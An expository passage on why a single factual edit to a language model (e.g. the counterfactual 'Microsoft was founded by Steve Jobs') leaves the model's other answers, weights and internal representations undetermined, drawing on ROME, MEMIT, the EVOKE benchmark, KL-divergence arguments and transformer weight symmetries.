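# The Identifiability Problem in Model Editing: Why One Factual Update Does Not Determine One Internal Change

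## What a model edit asks for and what identifiability means

Model editing is the practice of changing a trained language model so that it states a new fact, without retraining it from scratch. Edits are needed because a model's knowledge is only as recent as its training text. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2019 model that might still rate Theresa May a likelier answer than Boris Johnson when asked who is prime minister of the UK. Retraining a large model to correct one such answer costs too much, so researchers look for small, targeted changes to its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its outputs.

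An edit usually starts from a single sentence, but a model has millions or billions of weights and can answer an unlimited number of questions. The sentence determines very little about most of these, so many different edited models output the new fact equally well. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) described this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the data determine a single answer.

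### Next-token probabilities and the transformer layer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The models at issue here are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, and each new token joins the sequence from which the model predicts the following one. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define such a model as a collection of conditional probabilities, one distribution for each possible beginning of a text. Multiplying them along a text gives the probability of the whole:

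$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This definition does not include a list of facts. A model "knows" that the Space Needle is in Seattle in the sense that it gives "Seattle" a high probability after the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It also gives probabilities after opening words that appear in no training text.

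Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Write $h_i^{l}$ for the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them to the vector already there:

$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+m_i^{l}$$

Each layer only adds to the vector at each token, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For example, in "Microsoft was founded by", attention can add information that lower layers computed at "Microsoft" to the vector at "by". The term $m_i^l$ comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last token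 into next-token probabilities.

The MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Leaving out some normalization, and dropping the labels for token and layer:

$$k=\sigma\big(W_{in}(h+a)\big),\qquad m=Wk$$

The first matrix, $W_{in}$, maps the vector to a higher dimension, typically four times the original. The second, $W$, maps it back to the original dimension. The input to $W$ is the key, $k$, and the output is the value, $m$. These are different from the keys and values in attention.

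To see why the names fit, suppose keys had only two entries, with (1, 0) for Microsoft and (0, 1) for Amazon. The first column of $W$ would then be the value for Microsoft and the second the value for Amazon, so an editor could overwrite one without changing the other. Real keys have thousands of entries and overlap with one another, so a single matrix can store a large collection of key-value pairs only approximately. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as the matrix that satisfies $WK\approx V$ with the smallest possible squared error, where the columns of $K$ are keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values.

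This reading holds algebraically for any matrix, but whether the stored pairs correspond to facts about the world is an empirical question, and the early evidence was mixed. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues used the terms slightly differently, treating each row of the first matrix as a key and the matching row of the second as its value. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the token that followed the key's top passage. In the upper layers the match rate rose to about 3.5 percent, which is thousands of times better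 than chance but far lower than a lookup table would achieve. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still offers the key-value reading as one interpretation of the MLP.

### What an editor asks for

In the editing literature, a fact is written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates). An edit request specifies a new object for one triple, changing $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$. The running example, from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), replaces Bill Gates with Steve Jobs. Because a model takes text as input, the editor turns the subject and relation into a prompt, "Microsoft was founded by", and looks for a weight change that makes the model continue with "Steve Jobs".

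The new fact is deliberately false. Meng and colleagues built their test set, CounterFact, from false statements because a model may already assign fairly high probability to a true correction, which makes the edit look easier than it is. If the new object is false and starts out improbable, any success must come from the edit.

Researchers judge an edit by three criteria, though their names vary. *Efficacy* (or reliability) means the model states the new fact in reply to the edit prompt. *Generalization* means the model also applies the new fact to related questions. *Locality* (or specificity) means the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

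Each aim, even efficacy, can be interpreted in more than one way. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new object has become more probable than the old one. An edit from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs passes if the model then assigns a probability of 3 percent to Jobs and 2 percent to Gates. On another test set, zsRE, they required the new object to be the most probable answer.

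The meaning of "generalization" has widened over time. Early work tested little more than rewordings. For example, Mitchell and colleagues wanted an edit to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to carry over to "Who is the UK PM?". Ye and colleagues use the word for the ability to apply the new fact to complex tasks that the model did not see during the edit, including questions that require reasoning.

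Locality is the hardest of the three to test, because "everything else" covers an unlimited number of predictions. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, required an edit to leave all other predictions unchanged, but in practice checked a finite sample of them. The result can depend on which sample is chosen. When Meng and colleagues edited the model GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning, its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated questions from zsRE fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. On CounterFact, they tested neighbouring subjects for which the old object is the true answer (in the running example, another organization that Bill Gates founded). The share of cases in which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the new object fell from 78.1 to 40.4 percent.

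### Questions to ask after the edit

Zhang and colleagues sorted such checks into a benchmark called EVOKE. Its question types, applied to the Microsoft edit, look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Expected answer after the edit | Prompts in EVOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | one per request |
| Paraphrase | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | 2,062 |
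| Same subject, another relation | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975, as before | 458 |
| Same relation, another subject | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos, as before | 10,310 |
| Multi-hop | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College, no longer Harvard | 822 |
| Distracting prefix | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos, as before | 10,310 |

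Answering a multi-hop question requires the edited fact and at least one other fact. Here the model has to combine the edited fact, that Steve Jobs is the founder, with what it already encodes about his education.

EVOKE contains 1,489 edit requests, all counterfactual, and draws on the older datasets CounterFact, CounterFactPlus and RippleEdits. A typical entry changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. After the edit, the model should say that Hughes is native to Philadelphia, that he is still a musician, that the racing official Max Mosley still comes from London, and that the famous food of Hughes's home city is the cheesesteak. For the multi-hop questions, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the answer that was right before the edit and checked that the unedited model GPT-J could recall it, so that a tester can distinguish a return to the old fact from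 other errors. EVOKE has only 458 questions about the subject's other relations, so most edits come without one. The benchmark is still in use, and *FisherEdit* (2026) reports results on 1,000 of its records.

The wrong answers point to different rules that a model could have learned from the same edit. If it answers "Steve Jobs" when asked when Microsoft was founded, it behaves as though the name Microsoft alone determined the answer, a failure known as subject overfitting. If it names Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon, it has tied him to the founder relation regardless of the subject. A model that follows either rule still answers "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" as the edit requested.

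### Three families of method

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on text that states the new fact, adjusting the weights until the new object becomes probable. Learned editors use a second network, trained on many sample edits, to predict the weight change. The best known is MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, which transforms the change that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. Locate-then-edit methods include ROME (from Meng and colleagues), its successor MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit. These methods use research into how models recall facts to choose particular layers, then write the new fact into the second MLP matrix there.

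Other methods leave the weights unchanged and keep the new facts in an external memory or in the prompt. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods alongside those that change the weights. Memory-based and prompt-based methods are useful here mainly for comparison, since they don't involve choosing which weights to change.

### Identifiability and inductive bias

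A quantity is identifiable when the available data and assumptions allow only one value for it. The equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, because infinitely many pairs satisfy it, including x = 3, y = 7 and x = 6, y = 4. Repeating the equation does not help, but adding a different one, such as x − y = 2, identifies x as 6. A problem that leaves one quantity unidentified can still determine others. For example, x + y = 10 is enough on its own to show that 2x + 2y = 20.

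Someone who knows only that x + y = 10 needs some other basis for choosing particular values of x and y. Choosing the pair with the smallest sum of squares gives x = 5 and y = 5. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0 and adjusting only x gives x = 10 and y = 0. Both results fit the equation, and they differ only because the methods differ. In machine learning, a method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution among those that fit the data. Gordon and DesJardins quote a 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, because a method without it could not generalize beyond its data.

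An edit request is like the single equation. It specifies how the model should continue one prompt, and every edited model that complies belongs to the request's solution set. An editing method returns one member of that set. The original weights, the layers the method may change and the size of its steps all influence which one it returns. As Ye and colleagues point out, a method that changes only one layer rules out every solution that differs from the original model anywhere else.

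The request leaves three separate matters open:

- **Which other answers change.** One edited model may name Reed College as the university of Microsoft's founder, another may stay with Harvard, and a third may reply "Steve Jobs", although all three name Steve Jobs as the founder.
- **Which weights change.** Even if an editor had a complete list of the right answers to every possible question, different settings of the weights could produce exactly those answers.
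- **Which internal representations change.** One edit might alter the vector that the middle layers build at the word "Microsoft", so that it leads to Steve Jobs from there on. Another might leave that vector as it was and alter how the higher layers use it at the end of the prompt. The continuation of "Microsoft was founded by" can be the same in both cases.

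## Why one edited fact leaves the model's other answers open

Editing methods look for weights that make a new fact probable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how closely a model fits the text it is supposed to match. It compares a target distribution $p$ over texts with the distribution $q$ that the model defines:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_{x}p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

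The divergence is zero if the model $q$ gives every text the same probability as the target $p$, and positive otherwise. Ordinary training minimizes the average of $-\log q(x)$ over texts drawn from $p$. This also minimizes the divergence, because the two quantities differ by a number that doesn't depend on the model.

Because a language model predicts one token at a time, the divergence also splits into one comparison for each prefix, meaning each possible beginning of a text:

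$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_{i}\sum_{x_{1:i-1}}p(x_{1:i-1})\;\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid x_{1:i-1})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:i-1})\big]$$

A mismatch between the two next-token predictions counts in proportion to how often the prefix occurs in the target. A prefix that never occurs there has zero weight, so the model can continue it in any way without changing the total. Such a prefix also has no correct continuation to compare with, because the probability of a token after a prefix is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the prefix, which here is zero divided by zero.

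The data are guaranteed to determine all of a model's predictions only if every finite prefix has positive probability. Otherwise, models that differ only after zero-probability prefixes have the same likelihood, even with infinite data. Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability. Researchers usually choose among models that fit the training data by testing them on fresh data from the same source. That can't separate these models, because the fresh data never contain the prefixes after which they differ.

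### Two edited models with the same fit

Ye and colleagues apply this result to editing by treating the edit text as the whole target distribution. In the running example, the text "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" then has probability 1 and every other text has probability 0. The divergence reduces to $-\log q(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the edit text. Editors normally take the prompt as given and score only the new object, which leaves two terms if each name is one token:

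$$-\log q(\text{Steve}\mid\text{Microsoft was founded by})-\log q(\text{Jobs}\mid\text{Microsoft was founded by Steve})$$

Both terms are zero when the model is certain of "Steve Jobs". Now let $z$ be the multi-hop question "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" It is neither the edit text nor the beginning of it, so $p(z)=0$, and no answer to it affects the fit. Here are two models that an editor might end up with:

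| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft was founded by" | Steve Jobs, probability 1 | Steve Jobs, probability 1 |
| "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | Reed College, probability 0.9 | Harvard, probability 0.9 |
| Loss on the edit text | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants the model to apply the new fact would prefer Model A, but more training on the edit text would not turn Model B into Model A. Both models already minimize the loss, so its gradient, which training uses to change the weights, is zero. Real edits make the problem worse because they stop before the new object reaches probability 1, and more models meet that looser condition.

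The table treats predictions as though an editor could set each one separately. In a transformer, all the predictions come from the same weights, so changing one usually changes others. This sharing might rule out Model A or Model B. The general result doesn't exclude that possibility, because it concerns lists of conditional probabilities and not any particular architecture. Experiments are needed to find out whether one edited fact still leaves the other answers open in real transformers.

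### An experiment with a small grammar

Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language whose strings are a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. Every string follows two rules: the two letters occur equally often, and no a comes after a b. The training strings were up to 256 tokens long.

They then gave the models prompts of eight letters. Of the 256 possible prompts, only five can begin a legal string (aaaaaaaa, aaaaaaab and so on up to aaaabbbb). The other 251 have probability zero in the language, so the training data don't determine how a model should complete them. For example, the prompt aabaaabb already breaks the rule about order, but a model can still satisfy the rule about numbers by adding two b's. Reizinger and colleagues call this "rule extrapolation", and they counted how often the models did it.

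Models with ordinary training balanced the letters in 43.7 percent of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds (which set the starting weights and other chance elements of a run). To check that the ordinary loss did not depend on this behaviour, the researchers trained two more groups with an extra loss term on completions of illegal prompts. One group learned from adversarial completions that left one letter in excess, and the other from helpful completions that made the numbers equal. The extra term covered only the completions, so the models did not learn to produce the illegal prompts.

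| Training | Loss on the grammar | Completions with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| Helpful | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses are close, though the helpfully trained models fit the grammar slightly better. The ordinary and adversarial models differ in loss by less than one standard deviation, but their extrapolation differs by more than 40 percentage points. Even among the ordinary models, which shared their data, architecture and training procedure, one balanced the letters almost twice as often as another.

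Reizinger and colleagues compared the 43.7 percent figure with a chance level of zero, because untrained models never balanced the letters. But 69 of the 251 illegal prompts already contain four of each letter, so a model that stopped after every prompt would score 27.5 percent. A linear model did this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, a follow-up study by Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024). The ordinary transformers did better than 27.5 percent, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with zero suggests.

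The follow-up also compared the transformer with three other architectures trained on the same grammar: the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time while updating a memory; xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a different way of carrying information forward. All four completed the legal prompts perfectly. On illegal prompts, the transformer balanced the letters in 65.7 percent of cases, the xLSTM in 43.8, the LSTM in 37.6 and Mamba in 29.6. (These are averages of the highest accuracy in each run, so the transformer's figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 43.7 percent.) A slightly better fit to the grammar doesn't explain the transformer's better extrapolation, because its loss was the highest of the four, 0.022 against 0.019.

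These results answer the objection about shared weights, at least for small networks, by showing that sharing does not force models with nearly the same fit to agree elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of how much an actual edit will change a model's other answers, because these networks learned a toy language from random starting weights. An editor starts from a model that already has an answer to almost every question and usually changes it only a little.

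### Prompts that are rare but possible

A probability of exactly zero is a strong condition. It holds if the target is a single edit text, but ordinary text could well contain a question about which university Microsoft's founder attended. If the target gives every sequence a positive probability, an exact fit determines every prediction, but training only gets close to an exact fit.

For this case, Reizinger and colleagues introduce $\varepsilon$-non-identifiability. Suppose a distribution $p$ has some property, such as answering a certain kind of question correctly. The property is $\varepsilon$-non-identifiable if another distribution $q$ lacks it even though $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]\le\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly the same for both distributions.

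They study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American" and then another name, a model with this ability infers that the task is to state nationalities. They start from a theorem by Xie and colleagues, which assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models. These are simple random processes that move through unseen states and emit tokens. Under certain conditions, a model that exactly matches the distribution of such text will learn in context once the prompt contains enough examples.

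Reizinger and colleagues prove that an almost exact match does not guarantee this. For every $\varepsilon>0$ and every sufficiently large number of examples $n$, some distribution $q_n$ within $\varepsilon$ of the original gives the wrong answer. They construct $q_n$ in three steps.

1. Copy $p$ everywhere except in the final answer to prompts made of $n$ examples and a test item. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that $p$ gives to the best and second-best answers. Replace them with $\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}-\frac{\delta}{2}$ and $\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}+\frac{\delta}{2}$, where $\delta$ is tiny. The second-best answer now comes out narrowly ahead.
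2. Bound the cost. Only the final answer has changed, and the logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities is at most $\log\frac{2}{1-\delta}$. The divergence is therefore at most this number times the total probability of all such prompts.
3. Show that these prompts are rare. Each example must end with a separator in exactly the right place, and the chance of this is at most some constant $c<1$. For $n$ examples the chance is at most $c^n$, which gives

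$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q_n]\le\log\!\Big(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\Big)\,c^{\,n}$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while the answer stays wrong.

The proof shows that such distributions exist, but it doesn't imply that training will find one. It also uses a different $q_n$ for each number of examples. Reizinger and colleagues note that, in practice, even fairly small transformers with imperfect loss learn in context, and suggest inductive biases as the explanation.

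The same arithmetic applies to editing. Suppose an editor could train on a vast sample of text from a world in which Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. The university question opens one text in a billion, and the right answer, Reed College, follows it with a probability of 90 percent. If a model gives Reed College a probability of only 1 percent, the mistake adds less than four billionths to the divergence, so training on broad text alone would barely penalize it. To make the loss sensitive to the question, the editor would have to include it far more often than it naturally occurs.

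### Penalizing changes to other answers

Real editing methods do more than fit the edit text. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, first searches for a value vector that makes "Steve Jobs" probable after "Microsoft was founded by", including when random words precede the prompt. The search also penalizes any difference between the old and new predictions after "Microsoft is a", to stop the edit from changing what kind of thing the model takes Microsoft to be. When ROME then writes the vector into a weight matrix, it disturbs the other stored key-value pairs as little as possible, as measured by squared error:

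$$\text{minimize }\|\hat{W}K-V\|\quad\text{such that}\quad\hat{W}k_*=v_*$$

Here $k_*$ is the key for Microsoft, $v_*$ is the new value and $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix. A formula gives $\hat{W}$ from the key, the value and a sample of other keys, so an editor who runs ROME gets one particular model, with one answer to the university question. But the edit request did not determine that answer. It follows from the decision to use one layer, one extra prompt and squared error, and none of these choices involves universities or what the new fact implies.

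The editor could add more prompts to the penalty. Each one narrows the solution set by making the model keep its old answer to that prompt. If the university question is included, the model keeps answering Harvard; otherwise, the answer remains open. A penalty on change can't produce Reed College, because it only measures differences from the unedited model.

If the editor extends the penalty to every prompt, the instruction becomes "change this answer and nothing else". Write $x_e$ for the edit prompt, $P_{\text{old}}$ for the unedited model and $P_{\text{new}}$ for the prediction that the request demands:

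$$P^{*}(\cdot\mid x)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)&\text{if }x=x_e\\[2pt]P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule specifies a prediction after every prefix, so the behaviour is identifiable. One could therefore reasonably object that an edit request was never ambiguous and that researchers created the ambiguity by ignoring half of the instruction. The usual definitions of the task partly support this objection. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), for example, extends the new output only to inputs with the same meaning as the edited one. The university question has a different meaning from "Who founded Microsoft?", so if all such inputs count as unrelated, locality requires its answer to stay the same.

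The objection is logically right, but a lookup table could implement the rule by intercepting one prompt and passing all other text to the unedited model. The result would name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft and Harvard as the founder's university. For "Who established Microsoft?", it would still output Bill Gates unless the editor listed that wording as another exception. Direct questions about the consequences of the new fact would also get the old answers. The new fact could affect a later prediction only if the model had already written it. After "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs, who attended", the unedited model may well predict Reed College.

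Few people who edit models want an isolated change of this kind. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) describes a good edit as one that expresses the new belief consistently in queries about it. Which answers should change then depends on which queries are about the new belief. These might include queries about the founder's university, the founder's birthplace, or the name of the company's first chief executive. A complete list of the answers that should change would also make the behaviour identifiable (though not the weights), but the request does not contain this list.

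### Undetermined but not unpredictable

When several models fit an edit equally well, inductive biases determine which one results, and researchers may be able to predict which. The edited model's other answers are therefore not arbitrary.

Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive biases to a prior distribution over models. In Bayesian terms, suppose that two models $q_1$ and $q_2$ have prior weights $\alpha(q_1)$ and $\alpha(q_2)$ before any data $D$ arrive. Afterwards the ratio of their weights is

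$$\frac{\alpha(q_1\mid D)}{\alpha(q_2\mid D)}=\frac{\alpha(q_1)}{\alpha(q_2)}\cdot\frac{q_1(D)}{q_2(D)}$$

If both models fit the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and only the prior ratio remains, however much data there is. Mészáros and colleagues propose a prior that favours simple explanations, with a weight that halves for every additional bit in the shortest program that produces a model's predictions. No one can compute this weight exactly, so they offer the prior as an ideal rather than a method. They found a similar preference for simplicity in a transformer learning the a-and-b grammar. Early in training it favoured strings with the a's before the b's, which they argue is the simpler rule, and only later narrowed these to strings with equal numbers of each.

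A simpler network allows a more exact prediction. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied what models infer from newly taught facts in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. In their task, some people appear in training with both a fact ("lives in Paris") and its implication ("speaks French"), while others appear with the fact alone. The model is then tested on whether it supplies the missing implication, though the training data don't specify what it should answer.

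One experiment compared two versions of a one-layer, attention-only transformer. One version stored a certain matrix directly, and the other stored it as the product of two matrices. With large enough factors, the two versions can represent the same functions. The training data covered 80 people in 20 groups of four and included the implication for only one person in each group. Both versions reached zero training loss, but only the two-matrix version supplied every missing implication.

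The reason lies in how gradient descent treats the two forms. Huang and colleagues prove that, among the solutions that fit, training the single matrix leads towards the one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). Training the two factors leads towards a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. A small table illustrates the difference:

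| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| speaks French | 1 | ? |

Filling the gap with 0 minimizes the sum of squares, since any other number adds to the total. Filling it with 1 minimizes the nuclear norm. The two columns are then identical, so a single pattern accounts for the whole table, and the norm is 2 instead of about 2.24. Choosing 0 amounts to memorizing the data, while choosing 1 amounts to inferring that Raul speaks French.

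In the full problem, the proof gives the margin by which the correct implication beats its competitors. For the single matrix, the margin over the other possible implications is zero. For the two factors it is at least

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\,1\Big\}$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people in each group with and without the implication in training. With one and three, as in the experiment, the margin is at least 0.58. Someone who knew only the training data could not have said which version would generalize, but someone who also knew how the network stored its matrix could.

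This bias does not depend on whether the association is true. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on made-up people, and included pairings with no causal basis, such as a sport with a kind of music. They measured how each model ranked the intended answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank and chance would average 4.5. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real city-language pairs and between 0.17 and 1.28 for sport-music pairs, so the models had largely learned to infer a person's music from their sport. The effect was weaker in some other cases. When the researchers matched cities with the wrong languages, Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55, no better than chance.

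An edit gives a model less information than these experiments did, usually one fact without examples of other people or companies to show what follows from it. The proofs also cover a single simplified layer rather than a deep network. Ye and colleagues judge the relevant biases to be poorly understood for the methods that editors actually use. In their tests of MEMIT, even the optimization step size affected how the edited model answered other questions.

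## Why the same behaviour fits many internal changes

Even a complete list of the right answers would not determine the edited model's weights, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. Reizinger and colleagues call this parameter non-identifiability, and Ye and colleagues apply it to editing as a second reason why one request has many solutions.

Real edits constrain the model on only a few inputs, so they also allow weights that produce the same outputs on those inputs but different outputs on others. An extra prompt can reveal these differences, but it cannot distinguish weights that compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) similarly distinguishes weight changes that preserve a network's output on every input from "data-dependent" ones, which preserve it only on a particular set of inputs.

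### Weights that compute the same function

The simplest example is the order of the neurons in an MLP, where each neuron produces one entry of the key. Write the MLP as $W\sigma(W_{in}x)$, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_{in}$ with $PW_{in}$ and $W$ with $WP^{\top}$:

$$\begin{aligned}(WP^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_{in}x)&=WP^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{in}x)\\&=W\sigma(W_{in}x)\end{aligned}$$

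The first line holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to every entry, so reordering the entries before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because $P^{\top}$ reverses $P$. The key's entries are in a different order, but the value is the same for every input. According to Hugging Face's model card, each MLP in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, so the number of ways to order them has more than 60,000 digits.

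Networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also allow rescaling. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its activation, so halving its outgoing weights restores the original output. GPT-J uses a smoother function called GELU, according to the *GPT-j* documentation page for the ModelCenter software library. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84 and 2 into about 1.95, so doubling the input and halving the result gives about 0.98 instead of 0.84. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows only reordering for MLPs with GELU.

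Attention has more freedom. Each attention head forms a weighted average $\bar{x}$ of the vectors at different tokens, then multiplies it by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. There is no nonlinear function between the two matrices, so any invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse can go there:

$$W_OW_V\bar{x}=(W_OM^{-1})(MW_V)\bar{x}$$

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out that only the product of the two matrices is identifiable from the head's output. In GPT-J, $M$ would be a 256 × 256 matrix, and the model has 448 heads, so this symmetry alone gives about 29 million directions in which the weights can move without changing any output.

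A matrix and its inverse can also be inserted between the query and key matrices, which determine the weights in the average, but *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that position encodings can restrict this. GPT-J uses rotary encodings, which rotate parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The inserted matrix and its inverse then cancel only if the matrix commutes with these rotations.

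A change of coordinates in the residual stream has to cover every matrix in the model that reads from the stream or writes to it. The stream is a running total, so if only one layer wrote its contribution in new coordinates, the rest of the total would still be in the old ones. A matrix and its inverse therefore can't be inserted between an arbitrary pair of layers.

Normalization narrows the choice further. Transformers typically rescale a vector from the stream before a layer uses it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotations and reflections commute with RMSNorm because they preserve length. Stretching some directions more than others would generally alter the result. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but Theus and colleagues show that neighbouring matrices can absorb the extra steps. The remaining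 operation is RMSNorm, which allows the same rotations.

These symmetries make models look more different than they are. Theus and colleagues used them to align independently trained models, including versions of GPT-2, and could then move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's with little or no rise in loss. The list of known symmetries may be incomplete. For some small networks, mathematicians have proved that reordering neurons and flipping signs account for every case, but ReLU networks can have others. For example, a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero outputs zero whether its bias (a constant added to its input) is 0 or −1.

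Exact symmetries give a locate-then-edit method almost no freedom. The method changes only $W$ in the chosen layers, whereas reordering neurons also requires changing $W_{in}$, and rotating the residual stream requires changes throughout the model. Many changes to $W$ can satisfy the edit mainly because it constrains so few inputs.

### One key and 67 million weights

Locate-then-edit methods typically require $\hat{W}k_*=v_*$, the condition that ROME places on the key for Microsoft and its new value. Each row of $\hat{W}$ produces one entry of the value, so each row must satisfy one equation. GPT-J's values have 4,096 entries and its keys have 16,384. The edit therefore gives 4,096 equations for 4,096 × 16,384 = 67,108,864 unknown weights, leaving 67,104,768 dimensions free. If $\hat{W}$ is one solution, $\hat{W}+Z$ is another for every matrix $Z$ with $Zk_*=0$.

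A single row with two weights shows what this freedom means for other answers. Let the key be (1, 2) for Microsoft and (1, 0) for Amazon, and suppose the edit has to raise the output for Microsoft from 1 to 5:

| Weights | Output for Microsoft | Output for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before the edit | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (1.8, 1.6) | 5 | 1.8 |

All three edited rows satisfy the edit. The last makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, but it still changes Amazon's output. Requiring that output to stay at 1 would leave only (1, 2). Determining the whole matrix this way in GPT-J would require 16,384 linearly independent keys, each with a specified value. Even 10,000 such keys would leave about 26 million dimensions free.

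This count understates the freedom in some respects, because the edit request specifies the output "Steve Jobs" but not $v_*$, and many of GPT-J's 28 layers may be able to hold the edit. But most of the solutions are useless. A matrix $Z$ with enormous entries can satisfy $Zk_*=0$ and still ruin nearly every other answer, so editing methods add a rule for choosing among the solutions, such as ROME's squared-error criterion.

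Once an edit preserves the unrelated answers, how much the weights can still vary depends on the keys that ordinary text produces. If those keys all lie in a smaller subspace of the 16,384 dimensions, some nonzero change $Z$ to the weights leaves the layer's output the same for every one of them, so no ordinary prompt would reveal the change.

### From weights to representations

Editors choose internal vectors as well as weights, so we can also ask whether a model's behaviour determines the vector that produced it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) studied this question for steering vectors in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations (its internal vectors) to change its style or attitude. To make a model more formal, for example, they average its activations on formal prompts, do the same for informal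 prompts, and take the difference, $v$. They then add a multiple $\alpha v$ at a middle layer, which pushes the output towards formality without changing the weights.

Their proof that behaviour doesn't identify $v$ uses a linear approximation. Let $h$ be the activation and $o$ the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. For small $\alpha$,

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

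where the Jacobian matrix $J$ records how each logit responds to a small change in each entry of $h$. If a vector $v_0$ lies in the null space of $J$, then $Jv_0=0$ and

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

To this approximation, $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

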